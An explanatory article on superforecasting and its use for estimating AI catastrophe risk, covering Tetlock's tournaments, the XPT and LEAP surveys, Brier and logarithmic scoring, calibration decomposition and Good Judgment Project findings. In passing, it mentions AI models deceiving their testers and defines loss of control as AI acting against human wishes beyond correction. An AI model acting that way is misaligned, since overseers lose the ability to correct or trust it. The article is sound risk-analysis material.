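# Superforecasting and the estimation of catastrophic technology risks

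## What is superforecasting, and what is it asked to say about catastrophe?

Superforecasting is a set of methods for estimating how likely future events are. Researchers ask many people precise questions, score their answers once the outcomes are known, identify the best forecasters, and combine their judgments into a single number. The methods were developed using questions about politics and economics whose answers would be known fairly soon. Since 2022, researchers have also applied them to the much harder question of how likely it is that a new technology, especially advanced artificial intelligence, will kill a large part of humanity.

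A worry about AI becomes a forecasting question when it is worded precisely enough to be judged true or false. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked AI specialists and skilled forecasters how likely it is that the human population will fall below 5,000 at some time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The threshold avoids disputes over whether the event has happened if a few people survive, and the date sets a deadline. The team took its rule for deciding whether AI was the cause from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a large forecasting exercise of 2022. AI counts as the cause if the deaths would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, but for AI's substantial involvement within the year before. A pandemic would probably qualify if an AI system had designed the pathogen a few months earlier. A war between states racing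 to build the best AI is a harder case that someone would have to judge.

A question also needs an agreed way to resolve it, that is, to establish what happened so that forecasts can be scored. For smaller questions, McCaslin and colleagues often named a panel of experts to do this. One interviewee had proposed "major progress in interpretability", the study of what goes on inside an AI model, as a sign worth watching. The team turned this into three tests, any two of which would resolve the question. One was whether a paper on the subject had won a top prize at a leading machine-learning conference. Anyone can check that, but a prize is only a rough measure of progress. Most precise questions about vague worries involve a similar tradeoff.

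The extinction question has a simpler problem, which is how to score it. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the user lbiii (2024) posted a version titled *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* Forecasting closes on 1 January 2100, and the question is scheduled to resolve on 1 July that year. Most of the people now answering will be dead by then, and if the answer is yes, almost nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

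### From political experts to extinction

The research began in the 1980s, when the American psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected checkable political and economic predictions from a growing number of experts and compared them with what happened. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported that, on average, the experts barely beat random guessing. According to Slate Star Codex, a blog that reviewed Tetlock's later work, Tetlock's "hedgehogs", who explained everything by one big idea, did worse than chance, while his "foxes", who tried several perspectives on each problem, did a little better.

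After US intelligence agencies wrongly declared that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction, their research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran a forecasting tournament. From 2011 to 2015, teams of scientists competed to put the most accurate probabilities on the same world events. According to Slate Star Codex, Tetlock's entry, the Good Judgment Project, recruited 2,800 volunteers, found the sixty most accurate, and put them into teams. It then averaged their forecasts, pushed the result slightly away from 50% to offset the caution that averaging introduces, and won by a wide margin.

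Superforecasting won a tournament run by IARPA, which wanted better probability judgments from intelligence analysts. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert*, a reply to critics, that IARPA therefore needed questions that would resolve soon and give quick feedback. Its question writers looked for events they judged between 10% and 90% likely, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria in 2013 or a given gap between German and Spanish bond yields. They avoided questions so hard that nobody could improve on chance, and questions so easy that nearly everyone would get them right. The tournament therefore left out catastrophes by design. Tetlock and colleagues' example of a question that is too easy is whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow.

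In 2014, with a year of the tournament left, Tetlock, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and another colleague turned the project into a forecasting company, now Good Judgment Inc., according to Entrepreneur magazine. Tetlock and others later founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which has taken up the long-range questions. The institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In June 2025 it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey about the progress and effects of AI.

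### Who counts as a superforecaster

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes two ways people have become superforecasters. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of the IARPA tournament. The others performed very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and Good Judgment Inc. then added them to its pool.

Tetlock's team chose the 2% cutoff for superforecasters. Slate Star Codex objected to saying that 2% of people "are" superforecasters, because the results showed no natural break between them and everyone else. Their skill was real, since about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second year, which luck alone would not produce. A superforecaster is therefore someone with a very good record, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions.

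"Superforecaster" is also a US trademark, registered to Good Judgment Inc. in June 2016, according to GleanMark's *SUPERFORECASTER Trademark*. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, first used the word for the top forecasters on Metaculus, then switched to "expert forecasters" after learning of the trademark. McCaslin and colleagues note that seven of their eight superforecasters held the official title and the eighth had a comparable record. Differences this small hardly affect the results, but some writers use the word for anyone who forecasts well, so it helps to check whom a study means.

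### Forecasts, base rates and calibration

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 100%, that a defined event will happen by a stated date. Slate Star Codex uses the example of whether North and South Korea will fight a war that kills more than 1,000 people in the next ten years. A good forecaster starts from the base rate, which is how often such events have happened before. The Koreas had not fought for about fifty years, which suggests a chance of no more than about 20% per decade. The forecaster then adjusts for the details of the case. North Korea has fewer allies than it once had and may be less inclined to start a war, so the forecaster lowers the estimate to perhaps 15%. A poor forecaster relies on intuition and says 90% because North Korea seems reckless.

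Nobody can call that 15% right or wrong on its own, because it allows for both outcomes. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 15% chance to each of a hundred different events, about fifteen of them should happen, and the forecaster's other probabilities should match observed frequencies too. Checking this takes many resolved questions. The extinction question has no base rate to start from and no run of similar cases to check a forecast against.

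Studies of catastrophic risk usually compare superforecasters with domain experts. An AI researcher may understand in detail how a model could deceive the people testing it but never have had a forecast scored, while a superforecaster may have hundreds of scored forecasts and none about machine learning. The two groups can overlap, but when they disagree about AI, it is far from obvious which to believe. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about the XPT, says there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy carries over to technical fields like AI, to long-range questions or to events unlike those of the past.

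### Five outcomes that share a name

People use AI "catastrophe" or "doom" to mean quite different events. Two of the definitions below come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a LEAP survey of May and June 2026. The extinction threshold is the one McCaslin and colleagues used.

| Outcome | Meaning | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Large harm event | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Death counts and damage estimates |
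| Global catastrophe | Of everyone living at a given moment, more than 10% are dead within five years | Population figures |
| Extinction | The human population falls below 5,000 | Population figures, if anyone remains to collect them |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects | No agreed test for the second part |
| Loss of control | AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them | No agreed test |

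At today's population, a global catastrophe means more than 800 million deaths, about 16 million times the 50 deaths that define a large harm event. In the LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a large harm event by 2050. The median for a global catastrophe from AI by the same year was 5%, even assuming rapid AI progress.

Other studies define catastrophe differently. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a million deaths could count as catastrophic, and so could $100 billion in damage with no deaths. Experts who took part gave 18 of 24 AI risks an average chance above 10% of catastrophic results by 2030 if institutions carried on as usual. These estimates look far more alarming than the LEAP figures, but because the definitions differ, neither set can be used to correct the other.

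The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This is broader than extinction, because humanity might survive and still lose its future, for instance under a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Hadshar warns against comparing Ord's estimates directly with those of the XPT, since Ord's definition is broader and his estimates run to 2120 instead of 2100. The broader definition also makes forecasts harder to check. It is hard to say what observation would establish that humanity's potential is gone for good, whereas a census could establish that the population has fallen below 5,000.

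Loss of control and the other outcomes can occur separately. A terrorist could use an AI system that remains under human control to build a weapon that kills a tenth of humanity. People might also lose control of AI systems that go on to kill no one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, distinguished the two in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He expects permanent loss of control if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and adds: "If that happens then most people could die." A single figure for "doom" would combine an event he expects under that condition with one he considers only possible.

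### Why ask forecasters at all

For familiar dangers, counting past cases works better than asking people for estimates. An insurer, for example, can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of past fires. There are no past cases of AI wiping out humanity, so any estimate of that risk has to rest on somebody's judgment.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts, chosen because they disagreed about AI. The median participant in the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%. Because of how participants were chosen, the gap doesn't represent opinion at large, but it does show that people who have thought hard about the same outcome can differ by a factor of more than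 160.

Public figures also give their own estimates. Axios collected several in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic caused public alarm. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20% for extinction caused by AI, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% to things going "really, really badly". These estimates are hard to compare because only Hubinger's, as reported, has a deadline, and Amodei's outcome need not involve any deaths. None comes with a record of scored forecasts by which to judge its reliability. Axios adds that inside an AI company "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, in which case it is hardly a probability forecast.

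Tetlock and colleagues defend putting numbers on catastrophic risks. They argue that governments cannot prepare fully for every threat, and that choosing among threats relies on probability judgments, whether stated or not. They ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 on hearing that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%, and whether that president would have been more likely to act if the briefers had a proven record. This is a good argument for wanting calibrated estimates of rare disasters, but it doesn't show that anyone can produce them. They acknowledge that no one had tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters work on extreme risks.

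In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions that resolve quickly can be scored strictly, but their bearing on extinction is debatable. Questions about extinction itself are plainly relevant, but it may take decades before anyone can score them, and by then the forecasts may be useless. They propose asking both kinds and looking for ways to connect them. They also expect forecasters who see one to five years ahead, and revise often enough for governments to adjust in time, to be more useful than visionaries who see to 2100.

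That hope depends on skill at short-term forecasting carrying over to long-term questions, and nobody has yet fully tested whether it does. A forecaster who answers a hundred questions about elections and bond yields can learn within a year or so how good the answers were. There is no comparable feedback for a forecast of the world's population in 2100.

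## How is a forecaster's accuracy measured?

The simplest way to score a forecast is to measure how far the stated probability was from the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score squares that distance. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The average over many questions runs from 0, for someone always certain and right, to 1, for someone always certain and wrong. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, as Karger, Bastani and colleagues note in *ForecastBench* (2025), which introduced a running test of human and AI forecasters.

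Older Brier scores are twice as large as modern ones for the same forecasts. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so a 70% forecast of rain also counted as a 30% forecast of no rain. On a yes-or-no question the two errors are equal, so the score runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. Brier's example used ten real rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau, which scored 0.19 (0.095 on the modern scale). It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 (0.21 on the modern scale).

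The IARPA tournament used the older scale, so halving its yes-or-no scores makes them comparable with recent ones. Participants could also revise their forecasts. The organizers scored each day's forecast, averaged the days within a question, and then averaged the questions (Merkle and Hartman, 2018, *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*). A question that stayed open for months therefore counted the same as one that closed in a week.

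Since March 2026 the ForecastBench leaderboard has used another scale, the Brier Index, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced. It equals 100% × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50%. An index of 80.3% corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.039.

### Why honesty pays

Squaring the error matters because simpler rules can reward lying. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards forecasters points equal to the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone about to roll a fair die believes the chance of a six is about 17%. Reporting that belief scores 0.72 points on average, while dishonestly reporting 5% scores 0.80.

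A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect no better score than the one they get by stating what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is p and states q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)², and otherwise it is q². The expected score is

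p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecast q does not affect the first term, p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 90% and 0.30 from saying 100%.

The Brier Index can reward forecasters for reporting a probability they don't believe. A reader pointed out to the Forecasting Research Institute that, for a single forecast, the index depends on the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects an average distance of 0.42 if they forecast 70%, but only 0.30 if they forecast 100%. The institute acknowledged the error and explained that its rankings were unaffected, because converting forecasters' average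 Brier scores to the index doesn't change their order.

Even a proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if forecasters care about their average score. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, notes that someone who wants only to finish first does better by forecasting untruthfully. Deadlines can also encourage dishonest forecasts. For example, the question of whether a new person will walk on the Moon before 2030 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If scoring stopped at that moment, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus prevents this by including scores of zero in the average for the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date.

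### The logarithmic score

Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, as with the Brier score, a 70% forecast scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not. Metaculus bases its scores on this rule but keeps the original sign, so higher is better. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a confident forecast turns out wrong.

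| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event happens | Brier, event fails to happen | Logarithmic, event fails to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |

Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds less than 0.02 to the Brier penalty if the event doesn't happen, but adds 2.3 to the logarithmic penalty. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score that later successes can't offset. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. The choice of scoring rule matters especially for forecasts of catastrophe, because most of them are very small probabilities.

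The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores can also change who looks skilled on ordinary questions. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers ranked ten people who had answered the same 21 questions about world events by both scores, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15. One forecaster who liked extreme probabilities came third on the Brier score and last on the logarithmic score, while the person who came fourth on the Brier score came first on the logarithmic score. Ten people is a small group, and Merkle and Steyvers acknowledge that the rankings might agree more in larger groups. Both rules reward forecasters for reporting their true beliefs, so the choice between them depends on how much worse a confident miss is than a mild one for whoever relies on the forecasts.

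### Calibration and discrimination

An average score does not show what a forecaster is good at. In 1973 Murphy, working on weather forecasts, split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

To calculate them, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Write fₖ for the probability stated in group k, oₖ for the share of events in that group that happened, nₖ for the number of forecasts in it, N for the total number of forecasts, and ō for the share of all the events that happened. Then:

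- Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²
- Discrimination = (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)²
- Uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Miscalibration is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Discrimination is larger when outcomes differ more between the groups, and it improves the score by lowering it. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Meteorologists call miscalibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution".

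Suppose three people each forecast the same twenty events, eight of which happen. Ruth says 40% every time. Sam says 10% for ten events, of which one happens, and 70% for the other ten, of which seven happen. Ivan sorts the events into the same two groups as Sam but says 0% for the first group and 100% for the second.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
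| Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sam | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Ivan | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Ruth is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which of the twenty events to prepare for. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the general point that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. Ruth still had to know the base rate, which, as Brier noted, a real forecaster must estimate from past records.

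Ivan is badly overconfident but still beats Ruth, because he can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Under the logarithmic score, though, he would do infinitely worse than she does. His fault is easier to fix than hers. Anyone who has seen enough of his record can read his 100% as 70% and his 0% as 10%, which turns his forecasts into Sam's and cuts his score from 0.20 to 0.15. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that miscalibration is exactly this reduction. Discrimination is the difference between the corrected score and the score for always forecasting the base rate, here 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09. No such correction would help Ruth because, as Zhu and Ebert explain in a guide to checking weather forecasts, statistical adjustment can repair calibration but cannot add discrimination.

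In real forecasts, too, one forecaster can have better calibration while another has better discrimination. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, scored several AI models from 2025 on 1,499 questions about current affairs. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5, with miscalibration of 0.015 against 0.018. But GPT-5 had the better Brier score, 0.149 against 0.155, because its discrimination was higher, at 0.076 against 0.067.

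The decomposition can mislead if a forecaster never uses the same number twice, because each group then contains one forecast and its observed frequency must be 0% or 100%. Even random numbers would seem to discriminate perfectly. Analysts usually avoid this by grouping nearby forecasts, such as everything from 0% to 10%, which loses some precision. Merkle and Hartman note that the base rate of rain is meaningful, but a tournament may mix elections, stock prices and disease counts, where the choice of which outcome counts as "yes" is arbitrary. Rewording "Will the minister resign?" as "Will the minister stay?" changes the base rate, and can also change the calibration and discrimination figures.

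### Reading a calibration curve

A calibration curve plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points fall below the diagonal when events happen less often than the forecaster predicted, and above it when they happen more often. Overconfident forecasters have a curve that is too flat, because events they call unlikely happen more often than they predict and events they call likely happen less often, while underconfident forecasters have a curve that is too steep.

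The same plot also shows discrimination. Siegert describes miscalibration as the squared distance of the points from the diagonal, and discrimination as their squared distance from a horizontal line at the base rate, with larger groups counting for more in both. Ruth's curve is a single point where the two lines cross, while Sam's has two points far apart on the diagonal.

Brier published an early comparison of forecast probabilities with outcomes, using 85 rain forecasts. Rain was more frequent when forecasters gave it a higher probability, but it fell on only half the occasions when they gave it 80% or more. They could tell wetter periods from drier ones, but their high forecasts were too high.

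A point on a calibration curve can mislead if it is based on few forecasts. In a worked example by Kolassa with 64 forecasts, a quarter of the events given a 0% chance happened, but that was only two events out of eight. The points at the ends of a curve are often based on similarly few forecasts, or on very few cases where the unexpected outcome occurred.

### Comparing forecasters fairly

Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable because the expected score includes the term p(1 − p), which remains even for someone who knows the true chance of every event. On questions where the true chance is 50%, such a person scores 0.25. On questions where the true chance is 5%, a forecaster who wrongly says 10% every time scores 0.05 on average, which looks five times better.

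The problem is worse when people choose their own questions. According to *An IRT forecasting model*, they tend to pick subjects they know or events that look easy, so their average scores overstate their expertise. One remedy, proposed in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, is to compare each person's score with the score they should expect if their probabilities are right. This shows that Ivan is overconfident, since he expects 0 and gets 0.20, but it doesn't detect Ruth's ignorance, because her score is exactly the 0.24 she expects.

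Comparing forecasters on the same questions is better, because the unavoidable part of the score is then the same for everyone and cancels out. Metaculus's Peer score does this by taking 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question. The Peer scores on each question add up to zero, so a positive score means the forecaster did better than the other participants, who may themselves have been good or bad. In *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets*, Bosse compared the two forecasting sites on 64 questions that both had asked. Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.084 against Manifold's 0.107 and did better on 48 of the questions. The gap cannot come from one site having easier questions, though Bosse did not choose the 64 at random.

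When forecasters have answered different questions, researchers have to estimate how hard each question was. Atanasov (2023) describes methods ranging from simple rescaling to the statistical models used for school tests, which estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of test items together. ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on questions taken from prediction markets. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates the superforecasters' adjusted score on 57 such questions. They scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173.

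The Forecasting Research Institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Dominus reports that adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.81 for Peer scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. The adjustment is clearly worth making, but it assumes that an advantage on one set of questions would carry over to another. Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 and newer AI systems have answered different ones. Dominus found that the average forecaster's advantage over the market does vary by question and is largest where the market is least certain, but correcting for this only changed the superforecasters' score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

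### How many questions it takes

Suppose every event in a tournament has a true chance of 50%. One forecaster always says 50%, and another says 40% or 60% at random. The first always scores 0.25. The second scores either 0.16, which is 0.09 better, or 0.36, which is 0.11 worse. Being ten points off therefore worsens the average score by only 0.01 per question, while luck shifts the score on each question by about ten times as much.

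Over 100 questions, the expected gap in total score is 1, and luck typically shifts the gap by about 1. Aldous calculates that the worse forecaster has around a 15% chance of winning. The expected gap grows in proportion to the number of questions, but the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. At about 400 questions, the expected gap is twice the typical effect of luck, which is roughly the usual standard for statistical significance. The observed gap would still meet that standard in only about half of contests of that length. Meeting it in four out of five contests takes about 800 questions.

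The less accurate of two forecasters can win a tournament by chance, even over many questions. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. A forecaster with a typical error of 10 percentage points beat one with a typical error of 15 points only about three-quarters of the time. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Bosse simulated contests of 50 questions, and a forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average beat a perfect forecaster 24% of the time. These simulations assume that the questions are independent. Real tournaments need more questions, because ten questions about the same war provide less evidence of accuracy than ten about unrelated subjects.

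One commenter on Bosse's simulation asked whether a difference too small to show up in 100 questions matters. Bosse replied that being consistently ten points off does matter. For many decisions it surely does, even if it is hard to detect.

The more contestants a tournament has, the more likely it is that someone wins by luck. Aldous simulated 300 forecasters whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points. The most frequent winners ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the very best never won. The very best forecasters gave nearly identical forecasts and got nearly identical scores, while some of the many weaker forecasters happened to err in the right direction on question after question. The result assumes that forecasters' errors are independent, which is unrealistic when everyone reads the same news. It also weakened when Aldous made the whole field less accurate. It is still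 a good reason to distrust a single season's ranking. The evidence for superforecasters' skill is stronger because most of them kept their status in a second year.

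## What makes some forecasts more accurate than others?

To learn why some people forecast better than others, the Good Judgment Project ran experiments inside the IARPA tournament. It randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training and group work and compared their scores. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) reports on the first two years, which covered 199 questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, 83% of them men. They were more educated and more patient than most people, since all of them had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of psychological and political tests to get in.

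The first year had twelve conditions. Volunteers received either no training or about 45 minutes of training, in building scenarios or in probabilistic reasoning. Within each of these three groups, each person worked alone, worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, joined a team of up to 25, or traded in a prediction market. For the second year, the researchers took the five best forecasters from each condition and put these sixty people into five elite teams. They called this "tracking", after the practice of grouping pupils by ability.

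The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for forecasts made at different points while a question was open. The scores use the tournament's older scale, which runs from 0 to 2.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
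| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

### Training, teamwork and talent

Training had a modest effect. In the middle weeks it improved the scores of people working alone by about 8%, from 0.39 to 0.36. Over the tournament's four years, the project found that probability training improved scores by 6% to 12%. That is a worthwhile gain from a module that never took more than an hour, and the benefits lasted a whole forecasting season. The second-year figures may understate the effect, because some people in the "no training" group had taken the scenario course the year before.

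The training module taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates, extend trends with care and watch for overconfidence. In the fourth year, the researchers asked trained forecasters to tick which of ten principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that relied on comparable cases were more accurate, while the principles drawn from political science made no visible difference. Forecasters chose which principles to use, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that much of the training's benefit came from using base rates.

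Working in a team helped more than training did. Untrained team members scored 0.32 in the middle weeks, 18% better than untrained people working alone. Teams did better even though their members can talk each other into the same mistake, while people who work independently make independent errors that cancel out when their forecasts are averaged. In the first year, people who could see others' forecasts but not discuss them did better than those in isolation and worse than those in teams, so discussion seems to help more than seeing the forecasts alone. Team members also had extra instruction in explaining their forecasts and criticizing each other constructively, so an uncoached team might do less well.

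The superforecasters did best by far. Their score of 0.19 in the middle weeks was about half that of untrained individuals and a third lower than that of trained teams. This result is also the hardest to interpret, because the project did not assign people to the elite teams at random. It picked the best performers and put them all in teams, leaving no equally good group working alone for comparison. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and answering 95 questions against 61. Mellers and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that the project had partly discovered superforecasters and partly created them.

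*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) looked for differences among 743 participants who had made more than 150,000 forecasts. The more accurate ones tended to do better on reasoning tests, know more about politics and be more open to evidence against their views. They also spent longer on each question and revised their forecasts more often. But in the project's later analysis of all four years, reasoning ability, motivation, training and frequency of revision together explained only 10% to 20% of the variation in accuracy, and its measures of open-mindedness and persistence had no reliable effect. For an organization choosing forecasters from a group like this one, a scored record is a much more direct guide than tests, though tests might separate people better in the general population, where abilities vary more than among these volunteers.

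### One question from start to finish

On 1 September 2011, the tournament's organizers asked forecasters whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by 31 December. Mellers and colleagues describe how their best forecasters approached the question. The base rate and outcome used below come from that description, and the other figures are illustrative.

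The forecaster starts with the base rate. Confrontations of this kind had happened in roughly 20% of four-month periods, and the best forecasters made first estimates close to that figure.

A forecaster can check the base rate by breaking the question into parts. Suppose coast guards in these waters carry out about twenty tense arrests or boardings in four months, and one in a hundred ends in a death. The chance of at least one death is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, which is close to the base rate. If the result had been 2% or 60%, the forecaster would need to work out which of the two estimates was wrong.

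The forecaster then adjusts the estimate for evidence about the particular case. Suppose two of the governments have just quarreled over fishing rights, and the forecaster thinks such a quarrel is 1.5 times as likely when a lethal clash is coming as when one is not. Multiplying the initial odds of 1:4 by 1.5 gives 1.5:4, which raises the probability from 20% to about 27%.

Stating an exact probability can make a forecast more accurate. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report that rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10% made them significantly less accurate. On average, even differences as small as 27% versus 30% carried information.

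The forecaster then keeps revising. Even without news, the probability of a clash should fall as the deadline approaches. If clashes happen at a constant rate, a 20% chance over four months shrinks to about 10% with 60 days left and to under 4% with 20 days left. The best forecasters lowered their estimates gradually in this way. Frequency of revision was the strongest behavioral predictor of accuracy in the project, and Tetlock and colleagues cite later work finding that people who revise in small steps forecast better. When forecasters gave a 100% probability in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth.

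On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, so the answer was yes. Trained teams had an average score of 1.44 on the question, about what a person would get by saying 15% throughout. Untrained people working alone scored 1.31, equivalent to saying 19%. The trained teams were usually the better forecasters, but they did worse on this question because they had given the more likely outcome a higher probability.

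The last step is to review the error. One surprise doesn't show that 20% was a bad estimate. It is more useful to check whether the comparable cases had included any fishing arrests. It also helps to check whether, across all the forecaster's estimates near 20%, the events happened about 20% of the time.

### How much of the gain was less noise?

People might forecast better because they know more, lean less in one direction or are less erratic. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model to separate these causes. They illustrate the idea with a fair coin tossed twice. Forecasters must give the probability of two heads, which is 25% if they know nothing about the tosses. The average Brier scores below use the modern scale and follow from simple arithmetic.

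| Forecaster | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the tosses | 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss (information) | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time (bias) | 36% | 0.200 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The forecaster who sees the first toss and the one who sees an unrelated toss give exactly the same mix of forecasts. We can tell which of them has relevant information only by comparing their forecasts with the results over many rounds.

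For real events, the model adds up all the evidence that bears on the outcome, including evidence that has not yet appeared, and treats the event as happening if the total is above zero. Each forecaster has an impression of that total. Bias is the difference between the average impression and the average total. Information is the covariance between impressions and totals, or how closely they rise and fall together. Noise is the variance left in the impressions after subtracting that covariance.

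Satopää and colleagues used the model to compare trained with untrained forecasters, teams with individuals, and superforecasters with everyone else. In all three comparisons, accuracy improved mainly because noise fell, even with the training, which the project had designed to correct biases. In a passage on the working paper quoted by the blog Commoncog, Satopää attributes about half of the accuracy gains to noise reduction as a rule of thumb, leaving the rest to bias and information together. By that account, only teamwork reduced bias, while teamwork and tracking both added information. According to the summary of the published results in Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, training reduced noise only a little, while teamwork reduced it a lot. Teamwork also added information on short-range questions and reduced bias on long-range ones.

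These shares depend on the assumption that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they were aware, they would correct for both, and the model could no longer separate the three causes. Noise also covers everything from faulty memory to trouble turning a hunch into a number.

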